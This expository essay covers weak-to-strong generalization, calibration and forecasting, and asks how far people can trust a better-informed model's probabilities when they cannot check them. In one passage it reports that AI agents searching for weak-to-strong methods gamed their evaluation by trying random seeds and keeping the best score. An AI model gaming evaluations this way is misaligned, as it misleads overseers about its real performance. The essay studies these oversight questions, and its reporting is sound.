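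When the misfit is zero, the student has reproduced the supervisor's labels exactly and has the same error. In the example, a student that could learn a separate probability for each group of 25 claims would copy all four labels, and its error would be 0.045. To improve on the supervisor, a student therefore needs enough flexibility to express the truth but too little to express the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues similarly argued that plain training with unlimited labels should lead to perfect imitation, so any improvement in their experiment depends on the training being limited.

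The original theorem covers squared error, but language models usually train on cross-entropy. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to a wide family of losses that includes cross-entropy. It measures misfit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions and depends on their order. The result requires the student to minimize the divergence in the opposite order from normal training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 1% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is about 0.64 in the usual order and 1.61 in the opposite order, so this method penalizes a student more than normal training does for doubting a label that is almost certain.

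They also cover students whose possible functions don't form a convex set. Instead of one final layer, they train a weighted mixture of several, which adds an error to the guarantee that shrinks to zero as the number of layers grows. In their experiments, a mixture of 100 layers was enough for the misfit to predict the gain well.

### When disagreement makes the student worse

The imitation ceiling applies here too, because a student can improve on its supervisor only by disagreeing with it. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved that in classification the student's error can't fall below the supervisor's by more than a constant times √d, where d is the average KL divergence between student and supervisor. They call this a paradox because the training objective is to minimize the disagreement that improvement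 requires.

The same bound applies in the other direction, so the student's error can also rise by that much. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70 yes-or-no questions in 100, and the student disagrees with it on 20. If the student is right in 15 of those disagreements, it gets 80 questions right. If it is right in only 5 of the 20, it gets 60.

The two-pile example shows how Charikar and colleagues' guarantee can fail. If the supervisor's labels and the student stay the same but the labels are now correct, the four groups of claims are true 100%, 60%, 50% and 10% of the time. The misfit is still 0.04, but the supervisor's error is zero and the student's is 0.04, since the student has averaged away real differences between the groups. Realizability no longer holds, because no function that the student can learn gives four different probabilities.

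We can't tell from the labels alone which of these situations we are in. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a formula for students that work by projection, like the one in the example. The student's gain is the part of the supervisor's error that the student can't reproduce, minus the error the student would still make after training on true answers. The gain is 0.04 − 0 in the first version of the example and 0 − 0.04 in the second. Both terms depend on the truth.

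Li and Cai use two imaginary worlds to prove that, without true answers, no procedure can reliably tell whether the student improved on its supervisor. Both worlds have the same inputs, labels and trained student, and the misfit is 1 in both. In one, training made things worse, because the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. In the other, training helped, because the errors are 11.25 and 8.25. A procedure that works without true answers cannot tell the two worlds apart, so in at least one of them it will be wrong at least half the time about whether the student improved. Li and Cai also show that the missing information is limited, so a modest set of examples with known answers can be enough to determine this.

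Burns and colleagues had the correct answers, so they could tell that the student models were often right when they disagreed with the supervisor. Larger students agreed with the supervisor less than smaller ones did, and the difference was clearest on questions the supervisor got wrong.

### What happens to calibration

A more accurate student isn't necessarily better calibrated. Yao and colleagues proved a bound on how far the student's calibration can move from the supervisor's. For each possible answer, take the average gap between the stated probability and how often that answer is right, then add up these gaps. The total, M, runs from 0 to 2, and for yes-or-no questions it is twice the expected calibration error. The bound is

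|M(student) − M(supervisor)| ≤ 2√(1 − exp(−d)).

At d = 0.02, the right side is about 0.28, or 14 percentage points of expected calibration error on yes-or-no questions. A d of 0.02 is a small disagreement, about what a student would produce by saying 50% whenever its supervisor says 60%. If the supervisor's calibration error is 5%, the student's could be anything from 0% to 19%.

To guarantee that the two calibration errors are within one percentage point of each other, d would have to be about 0.0001. When the probabilities are near 50%, this means the student's probability differs from the supervisor's by less than one point. The bound is therefore informative only when the student is almost a copy of the supervisor, and it doesn't show whether a larger difference makes calibration better or worse.

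Yao and colleagues tested this on small GPT-2 and Pythia models, with up to roughly a billion parameters. The models predicted which of two replies a dataset recorded as preferred for being harmless. As in reward modelling, calibration meant matching recorded preferences. Larger students tended to be worse calibrated. When a student had a series of increasingly large supervisors, its calibration error first fell and then rose.

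Students trained for longer imitated their supervisor, the smallest model in their family, more closely, and so became less accurate but better calibrated. GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, even became less accurate than its supervisor, which was right 91% of the time. In these experiments, stopping early kept the gain in accuracy but left students less well calibrated. Longer training improved calibration because the smallest models were relatively well calibrated, with errors of 4% to 5% when trained on true answers. A badly calibrated supervisor would presumably pass on its miscalibration in the same way.

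### Deciding which labels to trust

The results from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, and recent work tries to judge which of the supervisor's labels to trust. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses the supervisor's internal activations at the end of its answer to predict whether that answer is correct. A small network learns to make this prediction on questions with known answers. It then scores the supervisor's labels on new questions, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

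The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest student in each of two model families, Qwen3 and OLMo2. The knowledge scores are averages over five sets of multiple-choice questions. Each version of a student trained on the same number of examples.

| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Trained on randomly chosen labels | Trained on trusted labels | Trained on true answers |
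| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Knowledge, OLMo2 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Chess, Qwen3 14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2 13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In two of the four rows, the trusted labels were about as good as true answers. In chess, the Qwen3 student did better with the trusted labels than with the dataset's own answers, mainly because of which puzzles the method selected. The method favoured easier puzzles, but that doesn't explain the gain, since randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty gave this student only 35.9% accuracy. A few of the moves that the dataset counted as wrong were in fact good, and replacing them with the official answers slightly lowered the student's accuracy. The OLMo2 student did far worse on chess with the trusted labels than with true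 answers.

The knowledge rows also show a weakness in the performance gap recovered. The OLMo2 student would score 81% before any training, because it starts so far ahead of its supervisor. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure how much of the improvement from training on true answers the student achieves. On that scale, this student achieved 12% with randomly chosen labels and 96% with trusted labels.

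This is encouraging for supervisors that are language models. It is less clear how to apply the method to people, whose internal activations aren't available. The nearest substitute would be their confidence, but selecting labels by the supervisor's confidence worked much less well for the OLMo2 student on the knowledge questions, at 75.1%. The method also needs a record of when the supervisor was right on similar questions. A network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions was still useful on others, but the scores became less reliable when the type of task changed, for example to chess.

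In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised a student with four billion, and the task was to predict which chatbot reply people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%.

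One of the methods the agents found treats a label as evidence to be weighed. It multiplies the student's odds by how much more likely the supervisor is to give that label when the answer is yes than when it is no:

new odds = student's odds × P(label | yes) / P(label | no).

Suppose the student assigns 80% probability to "yes" and the supervisor's label is "no". If the supervisor says "no" to 30% of true claims and 70% of false ones, the student's probability for "yes" falls to 63% and it keeps its answer. If the supervisor says "no" to 5% of true claims and 95% of false ones, the probability falls to 17% and the student switches to "no". The confidence loss applies the same weight α to every label, regardless of how reliable the supervisor is.

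The agents' method estimates these error rates separately for each example, using signs such as the supervisor's confidence and whether the student's answer changes when the question is reworded. It then trains the student on the resulting probabilities and repeats the process. The method recovered 78% of the gap. However, because it has no true answers to use, its error estimates depend partly on the student's own predictions. If the student is confidently wrong, the method could overestimate the error rate of a reliable supervisor.

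Other methods tested whether each label fitted the rest of the data. One kept the half of the labels that were easiest to predict from the student's internal representations, where similar examples tended to share a label, and recovered 75%. This should filter out random errors but seems less suited to misconceptions, which would produce the same wrong label on many similar examples.

Wen and colleagues are cautious about how far these results carry over. They tried two methods on other tasks. The better one worked for both mathematics and code, and the other only for mathematics. They also used Anthropic's production training system to train Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that weighs labels as evidence. The score improved by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that the model's initial answers weren't good enough because they asked it only for a one-word choice between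 two replies.

The agents also had feedback that people supervising a better-informed model would lack. They never saw the true answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. Some exploited this by trying different random seeds and keeping the one that scored best. The search shows that good methods exist for this pair of models, but finding them required scores computed from the true answers.

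### Small models as a stand-in for people

All these experiments rest on the analogy between a small model and a human supervisor. Researchers still use this analogy. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the weak model stands in for humans and the strong one for models much smarter than humans. Burns and colleagues themselves pointed out two ways the analogy may make the problem look too easy.

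Future models will probably imitate people more easily than the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments imitated small models. A language model reads a lot of human writing, mistakes included, but its early training doesn't teach it how a particular small model gets things wrong. A student that receives the label "Philadelphia" for the capital of Pennsylvania may recognize a human error and learn to reproduce errors of that kind. The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes could therefore reverse when the supervisors are people. In early experiments, Burns and colleagues found that students improved more when the supervisor's errors were hard to imitate.

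Fine-tuning may also elicit superhuman knowledge less easily, such as something a model has worked out that no person has written down. The language tasks covered things that people already know and have written about, so GPT-4 had probably seen many of the answers in some form, and the weak labels only had to bring them out.

Burns and colleagues tested this second concern with images. They fine-tuned a vision model that had learned from unlabeled pictures, using labels produced by AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The fine-tuned model became significantly more accurate than AlexNet, so weak labels can draw out abilities that a model never saw demonstrated. But it was still learning to name things that people can recognize. To study the problem of imitation, they suggested having third-graders supervise a strong model, whose answers adults could still check.

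## When departing from the human view improves accuracy

A student model can outperform its supervisor only by disagreeing with it, but disagreement can also make the student worse. Similarly, a model whose probabilities differ from people's can be more or less accurate than they are, depending on how much of the difference actual outcomes support.

### More than half of the departure has to be real

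Suppose people give a claim probability h and a model gives it probability q. The model's departure is q − h. Now take many claims with these same two probabilities, and write the fraction that turn out true as

t = h + r(q − h).

The reliable fraction, r, is the share of the model's departure from the human view that outcomes support. If people say 60% and the model says 90%, r is 1 when 90% of such claims are true, one third when 70% are true, and 0 when 60% are true. It can also fall below 0 or above 1. If only 50% were true, r would be −1/3, because the model moved in the wrong direction.

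By the earlier formula, reporting a probability x for these claims gives an expected Brier score of t(1 − t) + (x − t)². The second term is r²(q − h)² for someone who reports h, and (1 − r)²(q − h)² for someone who reports q. Switching from h to q therefore improves the score by

[r² − (1 − r)²](q − h)² = (2r − 1)(q − h)².

This is positive only if r is more than one half, so a departure improves accuracy only if more than half of it is real. This result comes from elementary algebra rather than a theorem in the literature.

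Switching completely from the human estimate h to the model's estimate q is rarely the best choice. The expected score is lowest at x = t, so the best report is h + r(q − h), which improves on h by r²(q − h)². The table shows both options when the human estimate is 60% and the model's is 90%.

| r | Improvement from reporting 90% | Best report | Improvement from the best report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
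| 0 | −0.09 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.25 | −0.045 | 67.5% | 0.006 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 75% | 0.023 |
| 0.75 | 0.045 | 82.5% | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.09 |

The last row matches the earlier example, in which people said 60% about all 100 claims and the model's probabilities were calibrated. In the second row, the model has information that people lack, but a person who adopted its 90% would be less accurate than one who ignored it. Moving a quarter of the way toward it would improve accuracy a little.

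### Estimating r from resolved questions

A single claim can't reveal r, but a record of resolved questions can. For each question, let y be 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if not. Then regress y − h on q − h with no intercept:

r = Σ(y − h)(q − h) / Σ(q − h)².

The questions don't need to share the same h and q. For any single question,

(y − h)² − (y − q)² = 2(y − h)(q − h) − (q − h)²,

and averaging both sides gives an improvement of 2r − 1 times the mean squared departure. With r estimated this way, the rule holds exactly for the questions in the record. Applying it to new questions assumes that they resemble the old ones.

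Here is an invented record of 20 claims.

| Claims | People say | Model says | Number true | r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 7 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 60% | 30% | 4 | 0.67 |
| All 20 | | | 11 | 0.50 |

People and the model both have a Brier score of 0.25, but the average of their probabilities scores better. That average is 75% for the first ten claims and 45% for the others, and its Brier score is 0.2275. The same is true whenever two forecasters have equal Brier scores but give different probabilities.

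In this record, the model also seems more reliable when it departs downward, but ten claims of each kind are far too few to show that. If the questions are independent, the standard error of r is at most about 0.5 / (|q − h|√n) for n questions with departures of the same size. Estimating r with a standard error of 0.1 takes up to about 280 questions when the model departs by 30 points, and up to about 2,500 when it departs by 10. Small departures are harder to test, but they also affect accuracy less.

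### Why r differs between subjects

A departure usually reflects something real but also contains noise. If the noise is unrelated to the real part, r is the variance of the real part divided by the variance of the whole departure. For example, if the real part has a variance of 0.03 and the noise has a variance of 0.06, r is one third. If all the noise were random variation between runs of the model, averaging ten independent runs would cut its variance to 0.006 and raise r to 0.83.

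When people have read something that the model hasn't, the model's departure from the human view partly undoes what they learned. Every run does the same, so averaging runs can't remove this kind of noise. So r should be high where the model has read more than people or can check its answer, and low where people have evidence the model lacks.

r therefore describes a model paired with a particular human view on a particular kind of question, not the model alone. The same forecast could have a high r against a hasty survey and a low one against a panel of specialists. r also depends on how often people are wrong. In the earlier case where people were right on 98% of questions and 45% of the model's dissents were correct, r is 0.44.

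A model can also have a low r because it exaggerates its departures from the human view. Doubling every departure would halve r, even though the departures would be just as informative about the truth. A developer can correct exaggeration by shrinking the departures, but no rescaling will help if they are unrelated to the truth.

### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting is a good way to test this because people and models can put probabilities on the same events, and the outcomes are soon known. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported projections that AI systems could overtake its best human forecasters by mid-2027. The two have since come close to a tie in its tournaments.

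*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results for spring. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the 297 questions put to 173 bots. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combined the Pros' forecasts into one and did the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their results on the other questions, so none were selected because they got lucky on the 99. The bots couldn't see the Pros' forecasts, so they couldn't copy them.

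The bots scored −1.25 against the Pros (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means that the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a smaller gap of −0.26, again between ten Pros and the ten best bots, this time from a field of 274.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Two-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
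| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 0.036 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 0.079 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 0.001 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 0.00001 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.49 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.935 |

The spring interval still allows for a real lead of almost five points for the Pros, so the high p-value doesn't show that the two teams are equally good. But the spring interval lies entirely above the one for the second quarter of 2025, so the bots have clearly improved relative to the Pros. The change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from chance.

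Individual results favoured people more than the team results did. Nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot in spring, and four did in summer. The best spring bot scored −4.51 alone, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, as we'd expect if averaging removes some of the noise in each bot's departures from the human view. Very large teams did worse because they included weak bots, and the summer team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

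The Pros also had the better forecast on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots scored −2.51 on yes-or-no questions and 3.47 on questions that asked for a number. Metaculus cautions against reading much into this difference, since only 21 questions asked for a number on a continuous scale. Metaculus has a commercial interest in the Pros' reputation because it sells their services, although a near-tie does little to promote them.

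The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times reported that on September 5, 2026 an AI won it for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. One developer in Texas built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros, because the people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters and the report includes no test of whether the ranking could be luck. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls such successes "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, so his caution runs against his commercial interest.

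### The claim of parity with superforecasters

ForecastBench is an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, so the price serves as their combined estimate of the event's probability.

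*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that superforecasters still had a modest lead over GPT-4.5, the best model then tested. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-values for the difference were 0.41 for a system from the startup Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

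These p-values show only that the data are compatible with equal accuracy; they do not prove it. The human data are also old and limited. Thirty-nine superforecasters made forecasts once, in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved. The systems answered later questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences in difficulty. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

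Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, and the 2024 exercise allowed little of either. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. *Not So Fast* also objects that ForecastBench shows forecasters a recent market price, so a model can score well on questions that include a price just by repeating the human view. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

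### Beating the market price

A model that copies the market price is exactly as accurate as the market. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), uses ForecastBench's public data to find which forecasters were more accurate than that. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests.

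Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Each difference would be significant if it were the only one tested, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues for judging each that way because others had singled out both before the analysis. For these two, r was probably above one half.

Dominus refers to the price that forecasters were shown, but the scores use the price from ten days later, when the forecasts were due. This makes the test somewhat harsher, because the later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 compared with 0.084. Most systems also did worse than the earlier price. On ForecastBench's index, where always saying 50% earns 50 points and higher is better, repeating the earlier price would earn 70.9. The institute's own baseline models earned 51.5 without seeing a price and 68.1 with one.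 Seeing the price improved their scores greatly, but they lost some of the benefit by departing from it.

A system with r between 0 and one half is less accurate than the market price, but it still has information that would make the price more accurate.

### Adding information to the price

Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the two things separately. They work at Bridgewater, an investment firm that would profit from knowing when markets are wrong. In their system, several copies of a language model search the news and forecast independently, then another copy looks up facts they disagree on. To find out what the forecasts add, they looked for the weighted average of the model's and the market's forecasts that came closest to the outcomes. If the weights must sum to 1, the model's weight equals r.

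| Questions | Market's Brier score | Model's Brier score | Weight on the model (r) | Brier score of the blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,610 from heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |

On the heavily traded markets, the model was clearly less accurate than the price, but the blend of the two was more accurate than either. The 95% interval for r excludes both 0 and one half, so the model's departures from the price contained real information, but people shouldn't have adopted them in full.

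The rule fits these figures well. The model's score was 0.0152 worse than the market's, which, with r at 0.33, implies a mean squared departure of about 0.045, or a typical departure of 21 points. The best blend should improve on the market's score by 0.33² × 0.045 ≈ 0.005, to 0.106. Alur and colleagues found the same score when they tested the blend on questions left out of the fit.

On ForecastBench, blending the market price with the model's forecasts did not improve them, possibly because the model's input already included the price. Its score of 0.075 matches that of the version given the price, while a version without the price scored 0.085. The blend was slightly worse than the model alone, probably because 76 questions are too few to estimate the blending weight well.

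The larger sample is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the 1,610 questions come from 322 markets at five dates each, and the five questions about one market share an outcome. The events had also already happened, so the system had to search old news without finding the results. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed information about the outcome, and excluding suspect answers on ForecastBench changed the score by less than 1%. *AI forecasting in 2026* still recommends not treating such retrospective tests as conclusive, because leaks are common. In a live test on 64 markets, the system scored 0.100 and the market price scored 0.111, but the sample is too small to distinguish this difference from chance.

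The live test also shows how much r can depend on information. Without access to news, the same system scored 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always saying 50%. Its departures from the price then mostly reflected its lack of news that the traders had.

A tie between a model and a market is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times found that an AI system did as well as the market at predicting decisions by the US Federal Reserve. If the system followed the market price, its forecasts were no use to anyone who could see that price. If it departed from the price and still tied, r was one half and averaging the two forecasts would have beaten both. The system's explanation that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers" suggests that it mostly followed the price.

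### What trading profits show

Some developers test their AI's departures from the human view by betting on them. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch bets on questions where its AI's forecast differs from the market's. Its portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi, initially worth $100,000, had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months.

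A contract that pays 1 if the event happens, bought at price h, earns y − h, which averages r(q − h). A trader who buys when the model's probability q is above the price will therefore profit on average, before fees, whenever r is positive. Such profits can show that the model adds information to the market, but they don't by themselves show that its probabilities are better than the market's.

These profits are weak evidence even about that. The $1.94 million was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best results among many traders will include a lot of luck. Both companies also have a commercial reason to publicize their successes but not their losses.

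### Training on outcomes

Developers can also train a model directly on outcomes. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess earns as much as a cautious one. Damani, Puri and colleagues changed this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026). Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model give an answer together with a probability q that the answer is right, and subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

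reward = c − (q − c)².

If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by reporting its actual probability. The first term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the model also does better by choosing the likeliest answer. For the model that assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible running times for Babai's algorithm, giving the first with 50% confidence earns 0.25 on average. Giving it with 100% confidence earns 0, and giving the second with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

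Not every proper scoring rule would work here. A logarithmic penalty also rewards truthful probabilities, but the 50% answer would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1, the reward for being right.

Damani and colleagues reported that RLCR made models much better calibrated without making them less accurate, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. The reward in RLCR doesn't depend on whether people agree with the answer. If the model sees the human view, it can use that view as evidence, and it earns the highest reward by giving it as much weight as past outcomes justify. In effect, the model learns r for the kinds of question it trained on.

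### Weighing biological evidence

Work on such methods has mostly used factual questions and mathematics. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, applied the idea to biology. The team is mainly from Edison Scientific, which develops AI for research, and has released its data and models so that others can check the results.

In their benchmark, EDB-Bio, a model estimates the probability that an experiment supports a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model is given up to 16 results from related experiments, but not the result that decides the question. The 96,000 training questions cover three areas: the effects of drugs on genes, which genes cancer cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with human traits. The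 test set has another 2,000 questions from each area. The researchers balanced the questions so that half the hypotheses are supported. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not score significantly better than that. But both distinguished supported hypotheses from unsupported ones better than chance. Given one of each, Claude assigned the supported hypothesis the higher probability about 75% of the time and GPT about 74%, compared with 50% for guessing.

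The problem was calibration. Igoe and colleagues call the models underconfident, meaning that hypotheses were supported more often than the models' probabilities implied. This can cancel out the benefit of good discrimination. Suppose a model sorts hypotheses into two equal piles, one 70% true and the other 30% true, but assigns a probability of 50% to each hypothesis in the first pile and 10% to each in the second. Its Brier score is 0.25, the same as if it had assigned 50% to every hypothesis. Adding 20 percentage points to each probability would improve the score to 0.21.

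In this example, r is one half when measured against a constant 50%. Moving the model's probabilities halfway toward 50% would help, but only to 0.23, because shrinking their departures from 50% doesn't fully correct a bias in one direction. A regression with an intercept would detect the bias.

Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration a little but worsened their discrimination. Training helped more. Igoe and colleagues trained three versions, called Ibis0, of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two state a probability in words, one of them after writing out its reasoning, and were trained with a reward based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and was trained on cross-entropy. All three beat a Brier score of 0.25 in every area. The classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, and gave the supported hypothesis the higher probability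 82% of the time. The versions trained on the Brier reward were better calibrated, with an average error of about 3 percentage points compared with nearly 7 for the classifier. Writing out the reasoning first made the results slightly worse.

Rescaling the untrained model's probabilities with a simple formula brought its calibration close to that of Ibis0. Fitting the formula also requires known outcomes, and rescaling can't improve how the model ranks hypotheses.

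The researchers also measured how far each new experimental result moved the models' probabilities, and what fraction of that movement the outcomes justified. This fraction, β, is similar to r, but it applies to changes in a model's probabilities and uses log odds. Every model had a β below 1, which means they all overreacted to evidence. The untrained Qwen model had a β of 0.13 when it answered without reasoning, so a jump from 50% to 90% should on average have been a move to about 57%. The version of Ibis0 that states a probability without reasoning reached 0.89. The classifier had the best Brier score but a β of only 0.41, so a model can give good final probabilities without weighing each piece of evidence well.

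Better probabilities helped with choosing experiments, but only indirectly. When Igoe and colleagues used Ibis0 to calculate how informative each experiment was likely to be, the first one chosen yielded about 2.5 times as much information as when they asked a leading model to choose. Asking Ibis0 to choose directly gave no such advantage. However, they measured the information using Ibis0's classifier, which may favour choices based on related probabilities. The method's choices were only slightly better than Claude's when judged by how much probability ended up on the correct conclusion.

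To find out whether the training carries over to new subjects, they trained the classifier on two areas and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the full classifier's performance on drug effects but only 26% on genetic variants. The model's probabilities were still roughly calibrated in the unfamiliar area, but its discrimination did not carry over because it lacked the knowledge needed to identify which hypotheses deserved higher probabilities.

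Igoe and colleagues point out that calibration may have carried over because, by design, half the hypotheses in every area were supported. A model that has learned to centre its probabilities on 50% would be about 40 points too high on average in a field where only one hypothesis in ten is supported. EDB-Bio also has no probabilities from biologists on the same hypotheses, so it can't be used to estimate r against expert opinion. That would require asking experts for their probabilities before the results are known.

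## Confidence that people cannot check

Estimating the reliable fraction r requires knowing which claims turned out true. Forecasting platforms can provide that record within months. But no such record exists for many of the questions where a better-informed model would be most useful, and it isn't always clear how anyone could get one.

### Ways to test a departure

Suppose people give a claim 60% and a model gives it 90%. What people can do about the difference depends on the question.

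| Possible test | Example | When people can learn r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outcome arrives later | Tesla's deliveries next quarter | After enough outcomes |
| Someone can check a proof or run an experiment now | A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | After enough checks |
| No check is within human reach | A 90% probability, with no proof, that graph isomorphism is in P | Not until a check becomes possible |

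People can check the Jacobian counterexample without trusting the model that found it, because it is an explicit formula and algebra is enough to show that it has the properties the conjecture rules out. Liu (2026) reports in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that a proof-checking program verified it within a day.

If a model gives only a probability of 90% for graph isomorphism, people have nothing to check. Suppose the model gives 90% to each of 100 open conjectures to which experts give 60%. If 90 of them are true, r is 1 and people should adopt the model's probabilities, but if 60 are true, r is 0 and people should ignore them. Until someone resolves the conjectures, people can't tell the two cases apart, because they see the same questions and probabilities in both. Asking the model for its reasons helps only if people can check the reasons. Li and Cai illustrate the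 same problem with two imaginary worlds that have the same labels and the same student but opposite results.

Sometimes people cannot check a claim only because checking takes too much work, and the amount of work can fall quickly. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, uses an old rule of thumb that it takes 40 hours to translate one page of an undergraduate textbook into a form that a computer can check. He assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long. At that rate, people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI's systems took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but the difference would still be large if the factor were much smaller.

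### What a track record can show

People might decide how far to trust a model on open conjectures by looking at its record on claims they could check. Suppose it states 95% for each of 20 claims, and at most one turns out false. That looks like good calibration. But if the model were right only 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would still do this well with probability

0.8²⁰ + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.012 + 0.058 ≈ 0.07.

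| How often the model is right | Chance of at most 1 error in 20 | Chance of at most 5 errors in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 74% | 62% |
| 90% | 39% | 6% |
| 80% | 7% | 0.002% |

Checking 20 claims gives some evidence of how accurate a model is. A model that is right 95% of the time is about ten times as likely to make no more than one error in 20 as a model that is right 80% of the time, but only about twice as likely as one that is right 90% of the time. Such a record is weaker evidence if someone picked the model because of it. Among ten models that are each right 80% of the time, there is about an even chance that at least one will make no more than one error in 20.

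Very high confidence takes far more evidence to support. If a model makes no errors in n checked claims, we can rule out an error rate above roughly 3/n at the usual 5% significance level. To support a stated confidence of 99.9%, the model would need about 3,000 checked claims with no errors.

Checking more claims doesn't help if the claims people can check differ in accuracy from the ones they can't. Suppose a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 claims. People can check 300 of them, and 95% of those are true, but only 70% of the other 700 are. The model will look very well calibrated no matter how many of those 300 claims people check, even though only 77.5% of all 1,000 claims are true.

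Developers can correct a model's errors only where somebody can detect them, so training should improve accuracy and calibration most on checkable questions. A model may have learned when its proofs tend to work because a proof-checking program scored millions of them. That record is some evidence that its confidence in its next proof is reliable, but much weaker evidence that its hunches are reliable on conjectures it can't prove. Igoe and colleagues' biology classifier, for example, lost most of its discrimination on genetic variants when it hadn't trained on them.

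A model's record on checked claims is evidence about its unchecked claims when similar methods produced both and people didn't choose the checked claims because they were easy. One way to get such a record is to draw a few claims at random from everything the model asserts and check them, however much work that takes. Another is to record the model's probabilities for open questions now and score them as answers arrive. This second method can still favor easy claims, because the conjectures that mathematicians settle soon are probably easier than the rest.

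### Consistency across related questions

People can sometimes show that a model's probabilities are wrong without knowing the answer to any of the questions. If P = NP, then graph isomorphism is in P, so the second claim must be at least as probable as the first. A model that gives 20% to P = NP and 10% to graph isomorphism being in P has broken this rule. It would have done better to say 15% for both, whatever the truth is:

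| What is true | Brier score for 20% and 10% | Brier score for 15% and 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither claim | 0.025 | 0.0225 |
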